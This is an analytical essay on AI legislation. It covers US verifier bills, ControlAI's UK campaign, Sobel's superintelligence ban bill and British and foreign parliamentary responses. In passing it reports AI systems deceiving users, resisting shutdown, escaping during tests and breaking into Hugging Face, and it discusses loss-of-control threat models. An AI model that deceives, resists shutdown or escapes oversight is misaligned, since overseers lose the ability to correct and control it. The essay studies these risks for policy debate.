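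Private verifiers have a different weakness, because AI companies choose who checks them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and gave high ratings to bad debt. The July bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the department can revoke a verifier's licence if it approves models that turn out to be unsafe. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Few firms would dare to take the work without that protection, but it means a careless verifier could lose its licence without having to pay for the damage.

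#### Trade secrets

A model's parameters and training methods make up most of what makes its developer valuable, and a leak from a tester who has seen them could help both competitors and China. This risk is largest under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because one department could collect the parameters of every leading American model. The bill's defenders can answer that the department already guards nuclear weapon designs.

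To keep secrets from leaving a company, the July FRONTIER Act would let the company require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Verifiers' reports to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and companies could black out sensitive passages in the public versions. If a company blacked out too much of a verifier's report, officials could challenge the redaction, and the department would have 30 days to review it.

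#### Late start dates

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so fast. The criticism applies equally to the July FRONTIER Act, although its dates are less obvious. The department has 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and must then license one, after which the largest developers have a year to hire a verifier. If the department took the full 180 days, the first verifiers would start work about 18 months after the bill was signed at the earliest. If no suitable firm ever applied for a licence, developers would never have to hire one.

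Both bills partly make up for this with emergency powers that would be available immediately or almost immediately. But these are a poor substitute for routine testing because officials need evidence of a danger before they can use them. A shorter deadline would worsen the shortage of testing methods and testers. Congress could instead start with duties that need no new institutions, such as incident reporting, and phase in the rest.

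#### The gap left by preemption

The Institute for Security and Technology's deeper worry was that preemption can take effect the day a bill becomes law, while the federal system that replaces state law takes years to build, so there might be a period with neither state nor federal rules. In September, ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, government-set standards, and mandatory independent audits.

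The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands, while Trahan's revision lacks the government standards. Neither these two bills nor Schiff's would override stronger state laws, so states could go on enforcing their rules during the 18 months. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules at once, which Obernolte and Trahan had set out to prevent in June.

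## How did more than 100 British parliamentarians come to back binding AI rules?

More than 100 British politicians have signed a short statement backing binding AI rules. It has few details to argue over, unlike the rival bills that members of Congress are debating. ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, collected the signatures. Its staff asked politicians for a meeting, warned them that AI could cause human extinction, and then invited them to sign.

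### The briefings

The campaign began in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings. Politicians attended 126 of these, and only their staff attended the other 14. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

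Many of the politicians knew little about the subject. They often have only two to five staff and little time to read technical papers. They were surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do it. One politician stopped a briefing halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has tried to bring up practical steps earlier in briefings. The first step is to sign the statement. The campaign then encourages supporters to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

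The first signatures were the hardest to get because no colleagues had signed yet. After 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing the campaign to other politicians, and each new signature took less work.

Parliamentarians signed the statement even though MPs and staff who saw it early on had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The way the statement uses the word probably helped.

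### What a signatory agrees to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They did so in 2023, and a politician can acknowledge that without sharing their view.

The second paragraph praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, then claims that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The third calls on the UK to keep its promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

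That promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so Labour MPs who sign are asking their own government to do what they campaigned on. That is a fairly safe request for a backbencher to make.

The signatories don't say what the regulation should contain. Licensing would satisfy them, but so might a duty to publish safety plans, if breaking it carried penalties. They don't ask for a pause or a ban, set a compute threshold or deadline, or define superintelligence. One reader of García Martínez's post on LessWrong asked whether specialised systems aren't also superintelligent at their own tasks. Anyone drafting a law based on the statement would have to answer that question.

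Someone who believes that superintelligence would compromise national security has good reason to want it banned, but might still prefer strict testing or an international agreement. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, and "guardrails". A general pause would be hard to combine with that investment.

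ControlAI itself wants a ban, and its founder argued for one in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). In August, its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, had a call to prohibit superintelligence at the top and the number of UK supporters further down. A visitor could easily conclude that all of them support a ban.

Some of the parliamentarians who back binding rules also support a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez writes that as politicians came to understand the issue, they began to discuss prohibition. On 11 September, just over 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a superintelligence ban, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. By then at least 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement, so about 20 or more of them did not sign the letter.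 The letter's count is therefore the better measure of how many British legislators support a ban.

### Who has signed

In May 2026, ControlAI's website listed 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures as signatories. Many of the best-known have held high office. Viscount Camrose was minister for AI from 2023 to 2024, in a Conservative government that chose not to legislate on AI. Others include the former defence secretary Lord Browne, the former culture secretary Sir John Whittingdale, the former development minister Anneliese Dodds, and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service.

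The signatories include two Northern Ireland party leaders, Claire Hanna of the SDLP and Naomi Long of the Alliance Party, who is also the region's justice minister. Liz Saville Roberts, who leads Plaid Cymru's MPs at Westminster, has signed too. The leaders of Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats have not.

No serving UK government ministers are among the signatories. By convention, ministers must defend government policy in public or resign. In December 2025, officials still maintained that existing frameworks already regulate AI, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, and a minister who signed would have contradicted that position.

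ControlAI accurately describes its supporters as cross-party, but the parties are very unevenly represented among the 44 MPs. Labour won 25 of their seats, the Conservatives three and the Liberal Democrats one. The other 15 MPs are from small parties, and include all four Plaid Cymru MPs, four Greens and five of the Scottish National Party's nine. These small parties hold about 3% of the seats in the Commons but provide a third of the MPs on the list. Conservative support is much stronger in the Lords, where members don't face reselection or voters.

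### How many have signed, and how many of those briefed

On 11 November 2025 ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter, the former environment minister Lord Goldsmith, less than a week after reporting 85. The number passed 100 in the second week of December, and ControlAI called its supporters the "world's first such coalition", as Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. The total reached 125 on 5 May 2026, and ControlAI's site still listed "over 125" in late August.

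García Martínez wrote early in 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the signatures were already slowing. ControlAI gained at least 15 supporters in the five weeks or so before it passed 100, but only about 25 in the next five months. The total barely moved over the summer, even after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Perhaps most willing politicians had already signed. ControlAI may also have stopped pushing the statement when it turned to the ban, or it may not have kept the website up to date.

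The most detailed figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good. The evaluation's co-author, who writes as lgonza, reports that 93 of the 125 supporters in May sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Commons and Lords together have roughly 1,450 members, so a little over 6% had signed.

The evaluation's figure of about 8.9% of all parliamentarians appears to be a mistake, because it can only be reached by dividing all 125 supporters by the membership of Westminster alone. The share is about 7% when the 279 devolved seats of the time are included. The 32 devolved supporters also have no vote on Westminster laws. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, so some of the 25 supporters there may have lost their seats or retired.

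ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May. The evaluation puts the signing rate at about 48.5%, excluding politicians who signed by email without a meeting or had made up their minds before it started. Dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78%, which overstates how persuasive the briefings were because it includes those politicians. At the 48.5% rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so the remaining 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come from the excluded groups.

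Emails from the public explain only a few of these signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to five to ten signatures, according to the evaluation, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Most of the other parliamentarians probably signed because a colleague had signed or recommended the campaign, as García Martínez describes.

### How the campaign compares with others

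The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns by the number of people who signed up per year and per member of staff working on Parliament. One of the eight, a Greenpeace campaign, recruited voters instead of politicians. The table shows the rest, with rates calculated from the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Sign-ups | Period | Per year | Staff working on Parliament | Per staff member per year |
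|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | About 50 politicians | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
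| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 6,900 | 1–3 | 2,300–6,900 |

lgonza concludes from these numbers that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. He or she adds that ControlAI started without the advantages the other campaigns had, such as founders with connections in Parliament, famous early supporters or existing public support. The People's Pledge, for example, signed up Boris Johnson within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum.

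The claim about speed depends on the start date and on which politicians are counted. The evaluation measures from December 2024, but García Martínez was already asking politicians to sign in September. Measured from September, the rate falls from 94 a year to 75, which is slower than the People's Pledge. The People's Pledge also counted only MPs, who made up about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters. ControlAI was therefore recruiting roughly 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge was about two and a half times as fast.

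The evaluation also says that ControlAI's approach produced more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour's, but its own figures don't establish this. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. If it had two, ControlAI produced more supporters per person, but if it had one, Zero Hour did.

The evaluation also rates the novelty of ControlAI's request as very high. Asking politicians to talk about extinction was unusual. The only sitting legislator it found who had signed a statement on the subject before the campaign was Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the kill switch bill. But the request to regulate the most powerful models was already in the governing party's manifesto, an advantage the evaluation leaves out.

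The result is still impressive for a small campaign. In under two years, three people with no contacts got 125 politicians to sign a text about extinction.

One limit the evaluation acknowledges is that some of the politicians might have reached the same view without ControlAI, since AI was constantly in the news. In reply, lgonza points out that no other country had so many legislators speaking about extinction. But Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, so its politicians had more reason than most to think about the subject.

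The evaluation also can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the three London advisers who used it. They might have succeeded with a different approach, and less able advisers might have failed with this one. The best evidence on this comes from Canada, where one staff member using the same method had won over 40 public supporters by November 2026, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026).

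Most importantly, gathering signatures from parliamentarians is not the same as passing a law. The Big Ask gained support more slowly per member of staff than ControlAI, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. Support can also shrink, as it did for the Conservative Environment Network, which fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

The evaluation recommends more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Its figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because it compares staff numbers, not budgets, and signatures, not policy changes. Its authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

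### What a signature is worth

Signing the statement commits a politician to very little. Signatories don't have to vote against their party or do any further work.

ControlAI replies that awareness has to come before policy. Andrea Miotti (2026) argues in the group's impact report that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless their leaders are convinced of the danger. García Martínez calls a public position a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a politician understands the problem and cares about it. A former policy worker similarly commented on LessWrong that getting someone to take the risk of putting AI on the agenda can be a success in itself.

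This is more convincing for the first supporters than for later ones. An MP who signed a text about extinction when the list was nearly empty risked ridicule, but that risk was much smaller once a former AI minister and a former defence secretary had signed. The September letter is better evidence of commitment because its signatories asked for something the government opposed.

The supporters are also self-selected. Miotti writes that ControlAI contacted all UK lawmakers at the start, and only about one in ten had agreed to a meeting by May. These were presumably the ones most open to the message, so we can't infer much about the rest from the success rate of about one in two. ControlAI has not published reasons for the refusals. They would be useful to know, because the campaign faces a different problem with politicians who think the risk is exaggerated than with those who agree but are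 afraid to sign.

Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI. The number of supporters is easy to check because their names are public, and a politician listed by mistake would probably complain. The number of meetings and the success rate are much harder to check because MPs don't have to disclose their meetings.

Another concern is that a campaign that depends on a few rich donors may reflect their priorities more than the public's. Press reports name one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* lists among ControlAI's backers. A simple financial motive is unlikely in his case, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and could lose money if governments restricted frontier AI. Miotti describes ControlAI's budget as small compared with the scale of the problem, and says the group had fewer than 15 staff.

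AI companies have far more access to the government than ControlAI does. lgonza used government records to count at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. The comparison is not entirely fair because ControlAI was mostly trying to meet backbenchers, though it did brief the Prime Minister's office. But ministers decide whether to introduce a government bill. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), they were still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go.

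## What have parliaments in Britain and elsewhere done with this support?

The 70 or so MPs and peers who wrote to Andy Burnham on 11 September wanted him to back the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher from Leeds, had introduced it three days earlier. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligent system built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports.

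### What the bill would ban

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would make building, deploying or operating such a system a crime.

Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, this definition doesn't require anyone to decide which humans to compare the system with, or on which tasks. But it could cover systems that most people wouldn't call superintelligent. A hacking program that adapts to its targets and can disable police computers might qualify even if it could do nothing else. The ban would apply to the government too, so it might cover some of the state's own cyberweapons.

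Sobel's bill, like the American one, restricts earlier stages of development. It lists four "precursor skills" that an AI system might have without meaningful human direction: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A model that already has these skills would stay legal, but deliberately making a model much better at one of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

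Good intentions would be no defence. A British security firm could commit the offence by training an AI agent to get better at breaking into its customers' networks, even if the customers had agreed to the break-ins.

A new general-purpose model could improve at a listed skill without its developer aiming for that, because better programmers tend to be better hackers. The court would then presume that there had been a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable expert would not have. Ignoring the precautions that the bill requires the Home Secretary to set would normally be enough to prove this.

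Automating AI research would be a separate offence with the same penalties. It would apply when an AI system largely shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" needs a definition like this. The definition's weakness is that an employee could approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them.

Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally order the destruction of the models involved.

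| | Sobel bill (ControlAI's draft) | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned system | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating the state's forces | AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Current leading models | Legal, but companies could not freely improve some of their skills | Probably illegal |
| Computing power | Big suppliers record who uses it and why | Pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
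| Regulator | Home Secretary | New federal department |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Start | Three months after becoming law | Pause begins at once |

### Enforcement and foreign policy

The Home Secretary could send inspectors into AI companies and order suspected offenders to stop an activity. Inspectors could test a model without letting its developer watch, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the test.

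ControlAI's draft would also give the Home Secretary an emergency power to use when nobody has broken the law. If one of the four skills is approaching a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop work for up to six months, and renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament. The American FRONTIER Act has a similar power but gives companies a hearing. ControlAI's draft has no hearing or special appeal, so a company would presumably have to ask the ordinary courts to review the order.

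The draft needs some legal tidying. Its penalty for ignoring the required precautions mistakenly refers to the subsection on the Home Secretary's duty to review them.

A larger limitation is that the ban would apply only to work done substantially in Britain. It would most obviously affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but Google could move the research to California. The Labour peer Luciana Berger told Ahmed that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", and the companies that make those models could keep training them at home.

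The bill would therefore also require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty banning superintelligence, hold a ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually. The treaty should include inspections and ways to press other countries to join. The bill requires talks with the Five Eyes countries, Britain's closest intelligence partners, but lets the Home Secretary decide whether to involve China. A treaty without China would not answer the main objection to a pause. The government could also meet its duty by seeking a treaty and failing to get one, since no British law can make another country sign.

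### Why the bill is unlikely to pass

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech to introduce a bill but no guaranteed time afterwards. The second reading was due on Friday 13 November, according to Stan. Bills introduced this way usually wait behind those of the 20 MPs who win a ballot for the best slots. When time runs out on a Friday, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". The sponsor can then only choose another Friday, again with no guaranteed time.

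Sobel's bill probably got no debate on the 13th. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

Only 24 of well over 100 private members' bills became law in 2022–23, and that was an unusually good session. Bills that succeed usually have the support of ministers, who can find extra parliamentary time for them. Ministers have already rejected Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day Sobel introduced it that the government was exploring narrower action on national security risks instead. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to raise awareness.

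Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has had a similar experience with a milder bill to regulate AI in general. It had its first reading in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage.

Sobel has also tried an amendment, which is a better route if it can be attached to a bill that ministers have already found time for. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is narrower than the definition in the bill if all three conditions must hold.

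### Debates in the House of Lords

Peers have debated superintelligence more than MPs have. On 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). The debate took place in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote.

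On 29 January the Lords debated superintelligent AI. According to the transcript site Westminster Brief, one speaker argued that countries had controlled dangerous technology before, citing a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The speaker probably meant the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent, since nearly every country has joined it and accepts inspections. But most armies had little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas governments and companies expect enormous benefits from more powerful AI.

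The same speaker repeated a comparison that Baroness Harding had made earlier that week. In the 1980s the Warnock committee, which advised the government on fertility treatment, proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Other countries copied the rule long before anyone could keep an embryo alive for that long. This is a strong argument for setting a limit early, when it disrupts almost no research. It may already be too late to set one for AI with so little disruption, because companies are spending heavily to automate their research. A limit based on precursor skills would also be much harder to check than one based on days.

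Ministers accept that the subject is serious but have not agreed to a ban. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd gave a written answer to a question about which new powers ministers were considering. She said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already regulate AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Lord Leong answered for the government when peers asked about superintelligence again on 3 February. He listed its work with the G7, the G20, the United Nations and other bodies, and said it was championing international safety standards and transparency (Parallel Parliament (2026)). This goes a little way towards meeting the international part of the January peer's requests. But safety standards assume that companies will keep building more powerful systems, which a prohibition would stop.

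Some peers want legislation but not a ban. In another debate, held in June, Lord Holmes called for a bill covering AI in every sector, on behalf of citizens, artists, businesses and investors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law could do a lot about hiring software or copyright without addressing frontier models.

### The promised government bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the most powerful AI models. In its first King's Speech, the list of planned laws that opens a session of Parliament, the new government said only that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. By early December 2026, 29 months after the election, it had not introduced a bill.

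Instead, ministers moved away from regulating developers. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told MPs that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under that approach, a bank or hospital answers to its usual regulator for how it uses AI. The approach does little about a model that escapes during a test, before anyone uses it. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

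The summer's break-ins did not change this. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The minister argued that existing security best practice and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", and promised £115 million for work on biological threats and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The main legislation in the statement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to protect themselves better.

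Two details in the statement weaken the case for relying on that bill. If best practice would have prevented the break-ins, some of the world's best-funded developers were not following it, which is a reason to make it compulsory for them. Narayan also wrote that all the affected organisations had already met their countries' cyber security standards. Higher standards for potential victims may help, but they don't control the systems that carry out the attacks.

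Parliament's committees have been pressing for more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published a week after Narayan's statement. It complained that the law leaves AI developers too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, a direct criticism of regulating only at the point of use. But its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and deepfakes, so it should not be counted as supporting limits on frontier AI.

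The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came much closer to such limits. On 18 November its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and legal powers to get access to models. One of the ten is headed "Power to stop". The list overlaps heavily with the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills in Congress. The committee can only recommend changes, but seven of its 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party, so ministers can't dismiss the report as opposition politics.

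Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led the Commons debate the next day, calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had previewed a Commons debate with similar demands in October, so November's may not have been the first. MPs had also discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where the opening speaker thanked two campaigners from PauseAI, a group that wants a halt (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A minister has to respond to backbench debates like these, but the government does not have to act on them.

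In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range could include the promised bill, but the letter's commitment is much weaker than the manifesto's.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always stay in control of AI. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI had just warned him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He proposed four principles: control over AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. The experts carrying out the independent checks might work inside the AI companies, as they would under the SAFE AI Act.

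The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) turns these into plans for a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It says Burnham "has asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible", but does not announce a law requiring this.

Byrne raised a good example of the difference at the hearing. Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Under the kind of law Byrne's committee had in mind, a regulator could have demanded the full document. When asked whether the labs would accept the four principles, Burnham described friendly conversations with them.

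Honest uncertainty may explain part of the delay. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. But the government doesn't have to settle all of these questions before it requires companies to report incidents.

### Canada, Germany and the European Parliament

In June 2022, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a "high-impact" AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The House of Commons industry committee spent months on the bill, and Yoshua Bengio urged its members in February 2024 to pass it quickly. But critics complained that the text was vague and left too much for ministers to decide later, and the government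 lacked the majority to pass it alone. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session.

Most of ControlAI's roughly 40 Canadian supporters have joined since then. They want something different from the old bill, which covered how companies sell and use AI and would have left much internal research unregulated.

The campaign has barely begun in Germany, where ControlAI listed one supporter in April 2026, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. The German statement called for a "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence, but said Canada should negotiate it, apparently because someone had copied the text from the Canadian campaign. German legislators can also do less on their own, because the EU's AI Act already sets most of the rules for AI developers.

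In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, published an open letter asking the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a world summit and agree on principles for controlling very powerful AI. They did not ask for a pause or a ban.

### Does a signature count for more in a parliamentary system?

A British government with a majority can legislate fast. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers take control of a private company's steelworks. If Burnham decided to regulate frontier AI, he would face no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule or the president's veto. Persuading the prime minister and a few colleagues could achieve more than persuading dozens of American senators.

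Until then, an ordinary member's support counts for less than it does in Congress. Labour's majority in 2024 was so large that nearly 90 of its MPs would have had to join the whole opposition to defeat the government. Only 25 Labour MPs were on ControlAI's list in May. A larger group can force a change by threatening to vote against the government. In the summer of 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop a welfare bill, and ministers dropped its main cuts to disability benefits within about a week. But those MPs were blocking a bill that the government needed to pass. Supporters of AI regulation have a harder task because they need the government to act, and ministers don't risk losing a vote by doing nothing.

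Canada shows that a parliamentary government without a majority can have as much trouble getting laws passed as an American president. Britain's current government could use its majority to pass a law that campaigners want, but the next government could repeal it about as easily.

Burnham's change of tone in November is the best evidence so far of what influences a prime minister. Byrne thought the four principles echoed the committee's report, and they do. But Burnham attributed the intervention to AISI, other world leaders and the AI companies.

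## Why do some retired military and security officials oppose a race to superintelligence?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who backed ControlAI's campaign, also signed the international *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, released the statement on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

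The best-known signers from defence and security are Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary from the time, notes that both names appear near the top of the statement's front page, and CBS News also reported them. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, also signed, as did Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon who testified to the House China committee in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, Beall and Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

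*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the organisers' press release, gives no reasons from Mullen or Rice for signing the statement. Wolfsthal, however, said that a technology as lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers know it can't escape human control. His position differs slightly from the statement, which would stop companies from developing such a system at all.

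The statement also leaves legislators with a lot to fill in. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and a few determined dissenters could block a consensus for years. The organisers describe superintelligence as systems that beat all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks on the page with the statement, but at "most" in the press release. Browne treats the statement as a ban, while Stuart Russell, one of the signers, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

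Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll behind this claim doesn't support it. In the poll, 5% favoured the current lack of regulation, and many of the other 95% could want some rules and still want to win the race. The more relevant figure is the 64% who said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

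### A weapon nobody controls

In 2026, while retiring from the House of Lords, Browne gave his reasons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI. He used to consider nuclear war the most dangerous threat to humanity, and now considers superintelligence a threat on the same scale. He writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent" because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. He argues that a superintelligent system could do all three, so whoever built one would be giving the most powerful weapon in history control over itself.

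From this he concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, so in principle all governments should be able to agree to prohibit it. He thinks Britain should ban it at home first and then build a coalition. He doesn't think the AI Security Institute can enforce a ban, since it tests companies' models only if they agree.

The argument is strong if governments share Browne's belief that nobody could control such a system. It is weaker if two rival governments each think the builder has a 20% chance of keeping control. If one is going to build it anyway, the other faces the 80% chance of disaster even if it stays out, and joining in gives it a chance of winning. Browne's reasoning therefore supports a ban that both sides accept, but gives neither much reason to stop alone. A British ban is easier to defend on these grounds than an American one, because Britain would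 give up less of a lead.

Browne also compares the present with the years before the first atomic test in 1945. Some physicists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, he writes, today's leading AI scientists see no means of controlling superintelligence. The comparison is a bit unfair to the other side, because nobody has equations for whether an AI system will obey, as the physicists had for the explosion. Warnings about superintelligence are expert judgements, and experts disagree, but being unable to calculate the risk is hardly a reason to go faster.

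### Time for safety work

Racing could also make a disaster more likely, because developers in a hurry test less. Rich Santomauro, a former submariner, writes in *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses* (2026) that everyone can lose a race in which "every safeguard is treated as a handicap."

This changes the calculation above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single careful builder has a 20% chance of keeping control, while two racing builders have only a 10% chance between them, split evenly. If a government stays out of the race, its rival has a 20% chance of ending up in control. If it joins, each side has a 5% chance, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. If disaster is worth 0 and victory 1, racing makes sense only for a government that values its rival's victory at less than one third. At these odds, people who think Chinese control of superintelligence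 would be almost as bad as extinction will want to race, while people who think it would merely be very bad won't.

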